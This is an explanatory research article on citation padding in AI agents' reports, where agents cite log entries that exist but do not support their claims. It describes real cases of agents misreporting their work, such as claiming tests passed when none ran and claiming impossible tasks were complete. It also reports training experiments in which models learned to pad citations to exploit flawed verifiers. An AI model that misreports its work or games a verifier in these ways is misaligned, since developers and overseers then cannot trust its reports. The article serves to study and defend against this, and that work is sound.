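# Citation padding in agent reports: log references that exist but do not support the claim

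## What does it mean for an agent's report to be grounded in its log?

Citation padding means attaching more citations to a claim than the claim rests on, so that it looks better grounded than it is. The problem arises when AI agents report on their own work. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to read files, run commands and edit code. It receives the output of each step, picks the next one, and writes an account of what it did when it stops. Some developers now train agents to support that account with evidence, and the obvious source is the log of the agent's own actions. An agent can cite the events that support each statement, but it can also cite everything it did, or cite a real event that has little to do with the statement. A checker that only confirms that the cited events took place will accept all of these reports.

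The log, sometimes called a trace, is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the outputs its tools returned. Each event is a log entry with an identifier, and a citation is a pointer from a statement to an entry. The scaffold, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, records the entries as events happen, so the agent does not write the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 coding sessions with real developers, relies on this. The agent writes its plan and final report, and both can be compared with the log.

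The report is the agent's account of what it did and achieved, and a claim is one checkable statement within it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, and that an agent resuming work in a new session depends on records from the previous one. Both may act on a false claim without retracing the steps behind it. Reading the log is seldom practical. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the median log held 59 actions and the median report four claims, and a report referred on average to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, but the reader then needs a guide to the entries that matter. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, distinguish visibility from auditability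 because reviewers usually start from a claim and work back to its evidence, and a flat list of events does not help them do this. A good citation helps by directing them to the entries that support the claim.

Some agents already cite their logs. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes Codex, a coding agent trained to cite the files it modified and the terminal commands it ran. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reproduces the model's standing instructions, which require a citation of terminal output to give the identifier of a chunk of output and a range of line numbers. The line numbers must be correct, the cited lines must not be empty, and the output must be "directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation".

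Whether an agent follows such rules depends partly on its training, including the verifier used in it. A verifier is the program, model or person that checks a report. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks many times, and each attempt gets a numerical reward based partly on the verifier's judgement. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the kinds of attempt with higher rewards become more frequent. This adjustment doesn't correct faults that the verifier misses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term reward hacking for cases where the reward rises while the true objective suffers. The same mechanism can also improve reporting. In early tests, Codex often claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI then penalised results inconsistent with the model's actions and rewarded the model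 for acknowledging what was missing. On synthetic test cases, the rate at which the agent correctly stated that it could not complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

### Four questions about a citation

Asking whether the log backs a claim means asking at least four separate questions, some much harder to answer than others.

A program can check whether a cited log entry exists by looking up its identifier. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its agent's tool calls a label, such as OCR_1 or Calculator_2, and verifies that the cited call took place. It separately checks that the cited evidence is authentic, which guards against invented quotations attached to real labels. A presence check confirms only that the citation and its target exist. Stronger technical guarantees add little to this. A cryptographic hash can show that nobody has altered a stored record but, as Brömme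 (2026) argues in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, it does not make the record's content true or show that the log captured everything that happened.

In a support check, the verifier has to read the claim and the log entry and decide whether the entry establishes the claim for the same object, under the same conditions and in the same version. An entry can be genuine and still fail this check. In one of the cases that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". There was a healthy result, but it was for an older commit, and the new build had not yet started. An entry can also support a claim in different ways. Yu and colleagues have their agent declare whether a sentence quotes a tool's output, condenses it or draws an inference from it, and the verifier then judges whether that relation holds. An inference leaves more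 room for error than a quotation.

A citation may be real and relevant and still add nothing. The natural test is to remove the evidence it cites. When Yu and colleagues built their training data, they removed or masked one cited piece of evidence at a time, left the rest of the log in place, and evaluated the answer and its citations again. If nothing changed, they discarded the record, because the citation was probably redundant, recoverable from other outputs, or unsupported by the source it named. But redundancy is not always a fault. Two independent measurements of the same thing are better than one, even though a strict removal test would find neither necessary.

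**Did the agent rely on it?** This question concerns how the agent arrived at the claim, while the other three concern only the claim and the log. Yu and colleagues note that a correct answer may come from faithful use of a tool, from what the model absorbed in training, from a lucky guess or from an ungrounded inference. An agent could write a sentence based on any of the last three and then search its log for something to cite. Research on retrieval-augmented models, which answer questions using passages fetched by a search, formally defines this kind of reliance as citation faithfulness.

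An agent may rely on a log entry that it has misread and that does not support its claim. The citation then accurately shows what the agent relied on, even though the inference was bad. An agent may also cite an entry that fully supports the claim but that it did not use to reach it. This second problem is mostly acceptable to a user who only has to decide whether to merge a change. It matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent's future reports, because an agent that states its conclusions first and looks for entries afterwards will presumably do the same when the log contains no supporting entry.

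### One log and three reports

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text. The agent's log has eight entries.

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| E1 | reads the issue |
| E2 | runs the full test suite, before any fix: 3 failures |
| E3 | edits parser.py |
| E4 | runs 14 targeted tests: all pass |
| E5 | runs a linter, a tool that checks code for style and simple errors |
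| E6 | edits parser.py again |
| E7 | lists a directory |
| E8 | commits and pushes to the branch |

The agent has three claims to make: C1, "parser.py was changed"; C2, "the full test suite passes"; and C3, "the fix is on the branch". Either E3 or E6 is enough to support C1. E8 supports C3, assuming the branch is the one the user meant.

Nothing in the log supports C2. The full suite ran once, at E2, and three tests failed. The 14 tests at E4 were only part of the suite, and they ran before the second edit. The log shows no tests after that edit, so it contains no test of the version the agent pushed at E8. C2 may still be true, but the agent has no evidence for it. Real reports contain such claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found "All tests pass" in a report whose session contained no test run, only text searches over the test files.

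Here are three reports that the agent could write about this work.

| Report | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | "parser.py was changed" (E1 to E8) | "the full test suite passes" (E1 to E8) | "the fix is on the branch" (E1 to E8) |
| Misattributed | "parser.py was changed" (E3) | "the full test suite passes" (E4) | "the fix is on the branch" (E8) |
| Careful | "parser.py was changed" (E3, E6) | "14 targeted tests passed before the last edit; the full suite was not re-run" (E4) | "the fix is on the branch" (E8) |

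The padded report has 24 citations for three claims, and all of them point to entries that exist, but most have no bearing on the claim they follow. The entries that support C1 and C3 are included, though the reader has to search for them. No cited entry supports C2, and one of them, E2, records the suite failing. Since the same list follows every claim, the reader can't use the citations to tell which claims are solid. The false assurance also takes longer to expose. A reader can confirm C1 by checking entries up to the first edit, but must go through all eight to establish that C2 has no support, and few people would do that with 59 entries.

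The misattributed report looks much better, with one citation for each claim. C1 and C3 hold up, although the report omits the second edit. C2 misreports E4, a real passing test run. It claims that the full suite passed on the file as it stood after E6, but E4 ran only 14 selected tests, on the file as it stood before E6. A reader who opens E4 sees a passing run and may be satisfied. To catch the error about scope, the reader must compare the tests that ran with the word "full" in the claim. The error about the file's version isn't visible in E4, and catching it requires knowing that E6 came later and changed the same file. A verifier given only the claim and the cited entry therefore can't detect it. For this reason, misattribution seems the more dangerous of the two faults, at least for readers who open citations.

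The careful report drops C2 and keeps what the agent established. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar rewording for a real case. An agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the actual program, and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The user's next attempt hung. The recommended wording states the result of the mock test and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

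Verifying even the careful report takes more than reading each cited entry on its own. E4 shows that 14 tests passed, but the verifier needs the order of E4 and E6 to confirm that they passed before the last edit. To confirm that something did not happen, such as the agent running the full suite again, the verifier has to check the whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply this in their matching rules, which count a statement that the agent left a file alone as supported when no entry shows the agent touching that file.

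### What a hurried reader sees

The nearest evidence on whether the first two reports would mislead readers comes from chatbots that cite web pages. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Each participant saw answers with no citation, one or five, and for some participants the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although participants trusted random citations less than valid ones. Participants checked only 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that carried citations, even though checking just meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address.

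Participants who saw five citations showed no more trust than those who saw one, which is some evidence against the idea that quantity alone persuades. They were also more likely to check the citations. But *Search Arena* (2025), which analyzed users' preferences among search-assisted answers, found that users preferred answers with more citations and hardly distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones. The estimated effect on preference was 0.29 for a supporting citation and 0.27 for an irrelevant one.

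By contrast, users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers favoured fewer but more diverse citations, and marked down answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. People who know a literature may check the sources behind citations more carefully, though these results do not establish that.

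None of these experiments used agent logs, so they can only suggest how developers would react. They suggest that many casual readers would accept the padded report and some expert readers would find it irritating. Both groups might well accept the misattributed report, because E4 is relevant to testing and readers who check only for relevance would not notice the error.

### Carelessness, habit or exploitation

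An agent could produce either bad report for different reasons. It may be careless and cite the wrong test run when its log contains several. It may cite out of habit, for example because the texts it learned from contain many references, whether or not anyone rewarded it for citing. Or it may have learned to exploit its verifier because reports with more citations scored higher in training, which is how padding arose in the experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues.

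The text alone does not show which of these caused the padding, because the report would read the same in each case. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked some unsupported claims by hand and draw no conclusion about intent. They write that the agent "may well have believed" it had reached the state it described. Better evidence would have to come from outside the report, for instance from comparing the same model before and after training, or from changing the scoring rule and checking whether the padding goes away.

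The cause matters little to a user reading a single report, since C2 lacks support either way, but whoever trains the agent needs to know it to choose a fix. A careless agent might improve with a better tool for looking up its own log entries. An agent that has learned to pad would probably use the same tool to find more entries to cite, so the trainer has to change the scoring rule.

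## Which checks reward citations that support nothing?

Before changing the scoring rule, a trainer needs to know which rules a padded report can satisfy. The three reports on the parser fix make a small test set because each of their claims can be checked against the log.

The simplest rule checks whether each cited identifier exists. *DR Tulu* (2025), on training models to write long research answers, includes such a score in the reward. The score is the fraction of distinct cited identifiers that exist in the store of retrieved text, or 0 if the answer has no citations. The padded report cites eight distinct entries, the misattributed report three and the careful report four. All of these entries exist, so each report scores 1.0. A rule that measures the share of claims with a citation also gives all three reports 1.0. Counting citations ranks the padded report first, although its citations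 are the worst, because it has 24, compared with 4 in the careful report and 3 in the misattributed one.

Looking up identifiers is more useful when a model cites published literature from memory than when an agent cites its own log. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked up 40,840 references written by twelve open-weight models and confirmed only 21.7% as real. The lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a database can't distinguish an invented work from one it doesn't hold. Lookups in a log are exact, but the agent can copy identifiers from its own history, so almost any report will pass. The score then barely varies between attempts and provides almost no training signal.

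Developers of other training environments already treat this kind of check as a defect. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate a computer, each with a scoring program. Before accepting a program, they scan it for forbidden patterns, including "bare existence scoring", where the program awards points because a file exists, without examining its contents. They also run each program on the untouched starting state, where it must return 0, and on a correctly finished state, where it must return 1. A check that citations are present would fail a similar test because it gives full marks to padded and careful reports alike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checks which read the contents too loosely can still pass their scan.

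### Recall, precision and F1

To do better, the verifier has to judge support. Evaluators usually summarise those judgements in two ratios and their harmonic mean:

recall = claims that their cited entries, taken together, support ÷ all claims

precision = citations that support the claim they follow ÷ all citations

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose first that the judge makes no mistakes and can consult the whole log. In the padded report, the evidence supports C1 and C3 but not C2, so recall is 2/3. Three of the 24 citations support their claims (E3 and E6 for C1, and E8 for C3), so precision is 3/24, or 0.125. F1 is then 2 × 0.125 × 0.667 ÷ 0.792, about 0.21.

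| Check | Padded | Misattributed | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cited entries that exist | 8/8 = 1.0 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| Share of claims with a citation | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/3 = 1.0 |
| Number of citations | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Recall | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Precision | 3/24 | 2/3 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1 |

Recall alone gives the padded and misattributed reports the same score. To compute recall, *DR Tulu* joins all the passages cited for a claim into one text and asks a model whether that text supports the claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). Adding an irrelevant citation shouldn't lower the score, because any supporting passage is still in the text, and a lucky addition can raise it. An agent that cites its entire log after every claim therefore gets the highest recall that its claims allow, without having to identify which entry supports which claim.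 The judging model may miss the relevant line in a very long text, which limits this strategy somewhat, but trainers shouldn't count on that.

Each citation that supports nothing lowers precision, and lowers F1 by a smaller amount, but an unsure agent can still raise its expected F1 by hedging. Suppose the agent behind the careful report can't remember whether it pushed the fix at E7 or E8. If it cites one entry and guesses right, F1 is 1. If it guesses wrong, precision falls to 3/4, recall falls to 2/3, and F1 is about 0.71. Citing both gives a precision of 4/5, full recall and an F1 of 0.89. At even odds a single guess averages 0.85, so the agent does better by citing both until it is about 62% sure of one of them. That seems acceptable, because few readers would mind one spare citation. A stricter version of precision, which counts a citation only if removing it weakens the support, would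 also penalise harmless duplicates such as E3 and E6.

F1's ranking is harder to defend. The padded and misattributed reports both contain the same unsupported statement about the test suite. Removing the extra citations from the padded report produces the misattributed one and raises F1 by 0.46. Replacing the unsupported statement with an accurate one raises it by a further 0.33. An agent that optimizes for F1 therefore gains more here from removing extra citations than from replacing the unsupported statement. It could also reach an F1 of 1 by deleting C2 and citing the other two claims properly, but the user would then learn nothing about the tests.

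Some rewards add part of the presence check back in. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another paper on training research agents, gives F1 a weight of 0.6 and a structural score a weight of 0.4. If the structural score is the share of identifiers that resolve, as in *DR Tulu*, the padded report's score rises from 0.21 to about 0.53 and the misattributed report's from 0.67 to 0.80. A report whose citations were all irrelevant would still score 0.4.

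### When the judge is lenient

These figures assume a perfect judge, but an ordinary one might pass C2 because E4 does record a passing test run. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* define full support as "Most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the snippet", and a judge could reasonably decide that C2 meets that standard. The next grade down, partial support, covers statements in which a small portion contradicts the source.

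Once the judge accepts C2, recall is 1 for all three reports. The padded report now has four supporting citations out of 24 and an F1 of 0.29, so its low precision still reveals the padding. The misattributed report has three out of three and an F1 of 1, the same as the careful report. With partial credit, its recall would be 2.5/3, or 0.83. Leniency therefore helps the misattributed report much more than the padded one. A judge who reads everything the padded report cites will at least find the failures at E2, which the misattributed report leaves out.

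Lenient instructions may suit research answers, where a statement often paraphrases a long passage and small differences don't matter. But a single word, such as "full", "deployed" or "all", can leave a claim about an agent's work unsupported. Strict instructions may not be enough, because judges also make mistakes. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), earlier work by Qian and colleagues showed that citation judges accept claims that the passage they are given doesn't support.

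### How human readers respond

Many training pipelines base part of their reward on human preferences, or on a reward model trained to predict those preferences. If people prefer padded answers, that reward will favour padding even without a rule that counts citations.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Search Arena*, where users put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. The analysis covers about 12,000 votes and estimates how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning. The coefficient for the number of citations is 0.209, so if two answers are otherwise equal, one that leads by one unit on the normalised scale has a 55% chance of winning. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, which both correspond to a chance of about 57%.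 Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Those last three estimates come from only about 800 conversations, in which a language model labelled each citation by comparing the claim with the web page. They are also correlations, as *Search Arena* makes clear, and models that retrieve more pages both cite more and may write better answers. On inspection, many of the irrelevant citations either pointed to loosely related sources or followed claims that differed subtly from the page. Users who did not penalise them were overlooking something closer to E4 than to a random log entry, so the result is better evidence about misattribution than about crude padding.

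Ding and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, but its evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Mean trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In their regression, the presence of citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random links lowered it by 0.27. The estimated gain from random citations over none is therefore about 0.13 points, but the standard errors are about 0.09 on each estimate, so the true difference could easily be zero.

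The penalty for random links is puzzling, because participants never checked about nine in ten answers, and in those answers random and valid citations looked identical. To produce an average gap of 0.27 on their own, the checked answers would have had to score almost three points lower, yet checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55. The regression also treats the ten or so ratings from each person as independent, which probably makes its estimates look more certain than they are. Part of the gap may reflect which people ended up in which group, as may part of the gain from having citations at all.

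The experiment also offers some evidence that padding can backfire. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, and answers with checked random citations were rated no higher than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference well within chance). But participants may have checked the answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues' theory of trust predicts, so the lower ratings don't show that checking caused the distrust. After participants checked a random citation, their ratings of the next three answers did not fall. If users of coding agents behave the same way, they will trust a report less when they catch padding in it, but they won't trust the agent's next report any less.

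The clearest counter-evidence comes from specialists. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analyses 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where the voters were researchers with access to the cited papers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning. In a set of 169 comparisons by annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them, the drop was 6.5 points, and mismatches between the inline citations and the reference list were associated with a drop of 10.1 points. These are also correlations, but they give a trainer some reason to collect preferences from people who know the subject and can open the sources, and to be wary of votes from casual voters.

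### How model judges respond

Human judgement is expensive, so trainers often have a language model compare the answers. Researchers say such a judge has authority bias when references sway it regardless of content. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this by adding book citations, website references or quotations from famous people to an answer, a method it takes from Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to the wrong answer, and also makes the correct answer more casual or hesitant. If the judge then changes its verdict, the citations may not be the reason.

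Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none, and measured how often the models responded wrongly. A fabricated citation on a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rate in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, by 6.5 to 13.9 points. They raised it in three others by up to 4.6 points and hardly changed it in the seventh.

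Simple deference to authority doesn't describe these models well, because some of them seem to become more suspicious of any claim with a citation, whether or not the claim is true. Padding a report with citations would therefore help or hurt an agent depending on the judge. However, the models were responding to a single claim, and a judge comparing two long reports may behave differently.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* comes closer to that setting. It had four open-weight model judges compare the same pairs of research answers as the human experts, but without access to the sources. On the small set of 169 comparisons, none shared the experts' strong aversion to extra or mismatched citations. But on the larger set, one judge, a model trained specifically for judging, penalised longer citation lists by 12.8 points per standard deviation. All four favoured more diverse citations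 on that set, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

That analysis measures diversity by entropy, which rises as an answer spreads its citations evenly over more sources. In the parser example, entropy is 3 bits for the padded report, which cites eight entries equally often, 2 bits for the careful report, and about 1.6 bits for the misattributed one. A judge that favors diversity would therefore have one reason to rank the padded report first, even if its length counted against it.

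The same work includes a small experiment on how citation errors affect model judges' preferences. Changing the publication years in a reference list, or scrambling the words of the titles, lowered preference for an answer by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer led to their own pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the four judges. The judges penalized visible errors much more than links to the wrong page. In an agent's report, E4 and E5 look equally valid, so a judge that can't open the log has no visible error to penalize.

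Asking the judge to explain its verdict may not help. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to answers, such as "expert" or a recent date, and found that the labels shifted verdicts. The written reasons rarely mentioned the date labels. The experiment did not involve citations, but it gives reason to doubt that a judge swayed by a long citation list would mention the list's influence in its explanation.

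Naboulsi shows what could happen if nobody checks citations. He trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed. He then gave it 3,600 pairs of answers from another family of models. Each pair had one answer from a base model and one from the version further trained to act as an assistant. The scorer preferred the assistant's answer in 86% of pairs, mainly because it cited more. The assistants averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base models 0.09. The figure fell to 79% when he included only pairs whose citation counts differed by no more than one, but one answer could still have a citation when the other had none. The result is a warning about rewards based on appearance, but it doesn't measure how often developers use them, because he built the scorer for the experiment.

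### What padding does to the cost of checking

Naboulsi observes that checking citations is the most demanding step and that most pipelines skip it. Padding adds to the work because, to compute precision, the verifier must judge every pairing of a claim with a citation. That is 24 judgements for the padded report, 3 for the misattributed one and 4 for the careful one. In a session of the median size that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, with 59 actions and four claims, citing every action for every claim would require 236. Recall needs only four judgements for the same report, but each involves reading the whole log. A developer short of computing power will be tempted to drop precision first, even though it is the part of the score that penalises padding.

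Human readers face a similar problem. If only one of eight citations supports a claim, a reader who opens them in random order must open 4.5 on average to find it. More citations may prompt more checking, but probably not enough to compensate. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, showing five citations per answer instead of one only raised the share of people who checked any during the session from 25% to 58%.

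Spot checks take much less work. A verifier that picks one random citation from the padded report has a 21 in 24 chance of finding one that doesn't support its claim, compared with only one in three for the misattributed report. Sampling a few citations from each report could therefore keep crude padding in check.

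## Do models pad their citations when they are trained against such checks?

At least some models do. Arunkumar and colleagues trained small language models to explain decisions in a setting where the quality of each explanation could be calculated. When the reward ignored irrelevant citations, the models added more of them, and their scores rose while their explanations got worse. Results from other experiments are more mixed. A reward for references that exist reduced fabrication without visible padding, and a model rewarded partly for its number of citations mostly stopped answering. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to train an agent to cite its own log under different checks and count the citations that don't support its claims.

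### A task where the right citations are known

In most training runs nobody knows the true quality of each attempt, so a score may rise because the work improved or because the model got better at exploiting the verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues got around this by using access rules, which developers use to control which tools an agent may call or who can reach a cloud service. Each rule set checks ten features of a request, such as the user's role, the tool, the destination of the data and the number of earlier violations, then allows or blocks the request according to the first rule that matches. Because the features take a limited number of values, there are only 124,416 possible requests, and a program can work out the decision for every one.

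The model receives a request, the text of the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A second program lists the features that the explanation mentions, and these mentions serve as citations. Every request contains all ten features, so any mention would pass a presence check, even if the feature had nothing to do with the decision.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Suppose a rule set blocks a request only when the user is an intern and the data is going to a public website. When it blocks such a request, the only minimal sufficient reason consists of the user's role and the data's destination, and the other eight features are irrelevant.

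The exact reward compares the cited features with these reasons:

precision = cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason ÷ all cited features

recall = the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

exact reward = F1 of the two, minus penalties for an overlong explanation or a wrong decision

This version of precision is not lowered by harmless duplicates. If an administrator sends data to an internal address, either the role or the destination is enough to allow the request. An explanation that cites either one gets full recall, and citing both does not reduce its precision. The same would apply to E3 and E6 in the parser example, which each show that the agent changed the file.

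Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed verifiers, each with one fault that real verifiers might have. In two of them, irrelevant citations don't affect the score. The sufficiency proxy scores how far the cited features determine the decision, and the recall-only proxy is the exact reward without its precision term. A third, the outcome-only verifier, checks only whether the explanation states the right decision, not the reasons given for it. Without the penalties, three explanations of the intern's blocked request would score as follows.

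| Features cited | Exact reward | Sufficiency | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and destination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role | 0.67 | below 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sufficiency and recall-only proxies give the best explanation and the padded one the same score. They also score the padded explanation above the one that cites only the role, while the exact reward ranks those two the other way round.

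### Measuring a verifier before using it

A trainer can look for such mistakes before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations for 60 requests and controlled exactly which features each one cited. Some gave the right reasons, some gave half of them, and some cited every feature. Others cited only irrelevant features, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. They used pairs of these explanations to calculate each verifier's selection error, the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the explanation with the lower exact reward. A tie counts as half an error.

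This kind of reinforcement learning depends on comparisons. At each step, the trainer generated eight explanations of the same decision and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A verifier can score every explanation 0.2 too high without doing harm, because the ranking stays the same, but if it ranks padded explanations too high, it pushes the model towards padding.

The selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy, 0.132 for the recall-only proxy, and 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, which is about chance level. The verifier's error comes mostly from ties, because good and bad explanations usually contain the same correct decision.

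The audit also records whether a verifier scores explanations too high or too low on average. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores them too high, as the sufficiency, recall-only and outcome-only verifiers all do.

### What the models learned

The main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. After initial training on example explanations, it had an exact score of 0.731 on 96 requests under rule sets kept out of training. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of it for 150 steps against different verifiers. They also scored every attempt with the exact reward, but only the chosen verifier's score influenced the training.

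| Reward used in training | Exact score at the end | Average features cited, first to last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, and 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, and 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact reward with 15% random errors, two runs | 0.678 and 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, and 3.9 to 4.5 |
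| Model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the proxy score reached 0.940 on the held-out requests while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only run ended with a proxy score of 0.974 and an exact score of 0.692. Anyone watching only the proxy score would have thought training was going very well.

The two exact-reward runs ended at 0.871 on average, about 0.20 above the first sufficiency run. Only 0.06 of that gap came from the model in the sufficiency run getting worse than it was at the start. The rest was improvement that it didn't make.

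One padded explanation from late in the first sufficiency run cited eight features, only three of which determined the decision. It received a perfect sufficiency score and an exact score of 0.55. It looks thorough because it mentions the user's role, the missing authentication, the sensitive data, the public destination and the earlier violations. It isn't especially long, and explanations in the sufficiency runs got shorter on average, from 65 words to 57 and from 68 to 58, so a trainer who watched only for growing length would have missed the problem.

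The comparison also distinguishes over-citing that existed before training from over-citing that exploits the reward, which can't be done from the text of a single report. The models already cited more features than they needed before this training began, and Arunkumar and colleagues point to earlier measurements in which prompted explanations had a precision of only about 0.50 to 0.54, even for frontier models. The exact reward reduced over-citing in one run and kept it low in the other, while the sufficiency and recall-only rewards made it worse. The runs started from the same model and differed in the scoring rule, so the rule is the most likely reason for the difference.

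The outcome-only run didn't produce padding. Its score reached the maximum almost immediately, and all eight explanations in a group usually received the same score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. On this evidence, a presence check on an agent's log, which almost every report passes, would mostly leave the agent's habits unchanged. It still isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the few remaining updates can change a model's behavior in any direction. In one later outcome-only run, the loss of exact reward was as large as under the sufficiency proxy.

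Random errors lowered quality about as much as the optimistic proxies did, but they did not increase the number of citations. A fall in quality is therefore not enough to show padding, so the trainer must also count citations.

The run with a model judge did no measurable harm. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features that each explanation cited, and a program then compared that list with the true reasons. This result, from a single run, suggests that a model can read citations accurately enough for training. It provides little evidence about whether a model can decide if a log entry supports a claim, which is the harder part of checking an agent's report.

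### How well the result holds up

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to reduce their findings to a formula. They define damage as the final exact score of a model trained on the exact reward minus that of the model trained on the flawed verifier, and estimate that

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of training steps that taught the model something

The slope was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A plausible explanation is that an optimistic verifier gives the model something easy to aim for, such as citing every feature, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good attempts. Both slopes came from fitting the formula to 13 runs that had already finished. A repeat in different software gave slopes of 0.565 and 0.175. The optimistic slope was steeper both times, but a trainer could not use either pair of numbers to predict how much damage a new verifier would do.

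Padding also appeared in the repeat runs. In ten comparisons, with two small models and various training settings, the model trained on the sufficiency proxy always cited more features and ended below its exact-reward counterpart. The difference was more than two standard errors in seven comparisons. But the shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training could explain this gap, and none did.

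The recall-only proxy did slightly less damage than the sufficiency proxy in the original runs, but more in the matching repeat run (0.122 against 0.083). Both seem to encourage padding, but it is unclear which is worse.

One result suggests that more capable models may suffer more damage. Phi-3.5-mini, the weaker of the two models, suffered almost none at first. After longer initial training raised the final score of its exact-reward version from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage under the sufficiency proxy rose from 0.017 to 0.087. Padding can do less damage to a model that already explains its decisions badly. But extra initial training did not increase the damage for Qwen3-4B, and an attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory, so these experiments don't show how a much larger model would respond.

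Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether padding carried over to real access policies. They collected explanations for 80 requests under five public policies that the models had never trained on. The model trained on the sufficiency proxy cited nearly every feature. Its recall was 0.965, its precision was 0.702, and its F1 was 0.779, the highest F1 of the six models tested. The two exact-reward models had F1 scores of 0.740 and 0.745, and the model without this training scored 0.728.

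The intervals around these F1 scores all overlap, so the ranking may be due to chance. The high recall is not due to chance, and it shows that the padded model's tendency to cite everything carried over to new policies. This didn't show up in F1 partly because there was so little irrelevant material to cite, as three of the five policies have five features or fewer. Compared with the untrained model, the padded model gained 0.165 in recall and lost only 0.015 in precision.

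Training directly on other real policies produced little padding and no measurable damage. The task was so easy that most explanations in a group received the same score, even under the exact reward, so there was little for any of the models to learn.

### When rewarding existence works

For a model that invents references, a presence check can be a useful reward. In a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions from memory with references. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward was

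R = (real references − 2 × fabricated references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

with a fixed score of −1 for an answer that cited nothing.

At the best point in training, the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 questions that the model had not trained on. The number of references per answer barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.7, but the total number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. Results improved on 30 of the 40 questions. The gain is worthwhile, but most references were still fabricated, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did better without this training, at 68.5%. The project used only one random seed, and results worsened slightly with further training.

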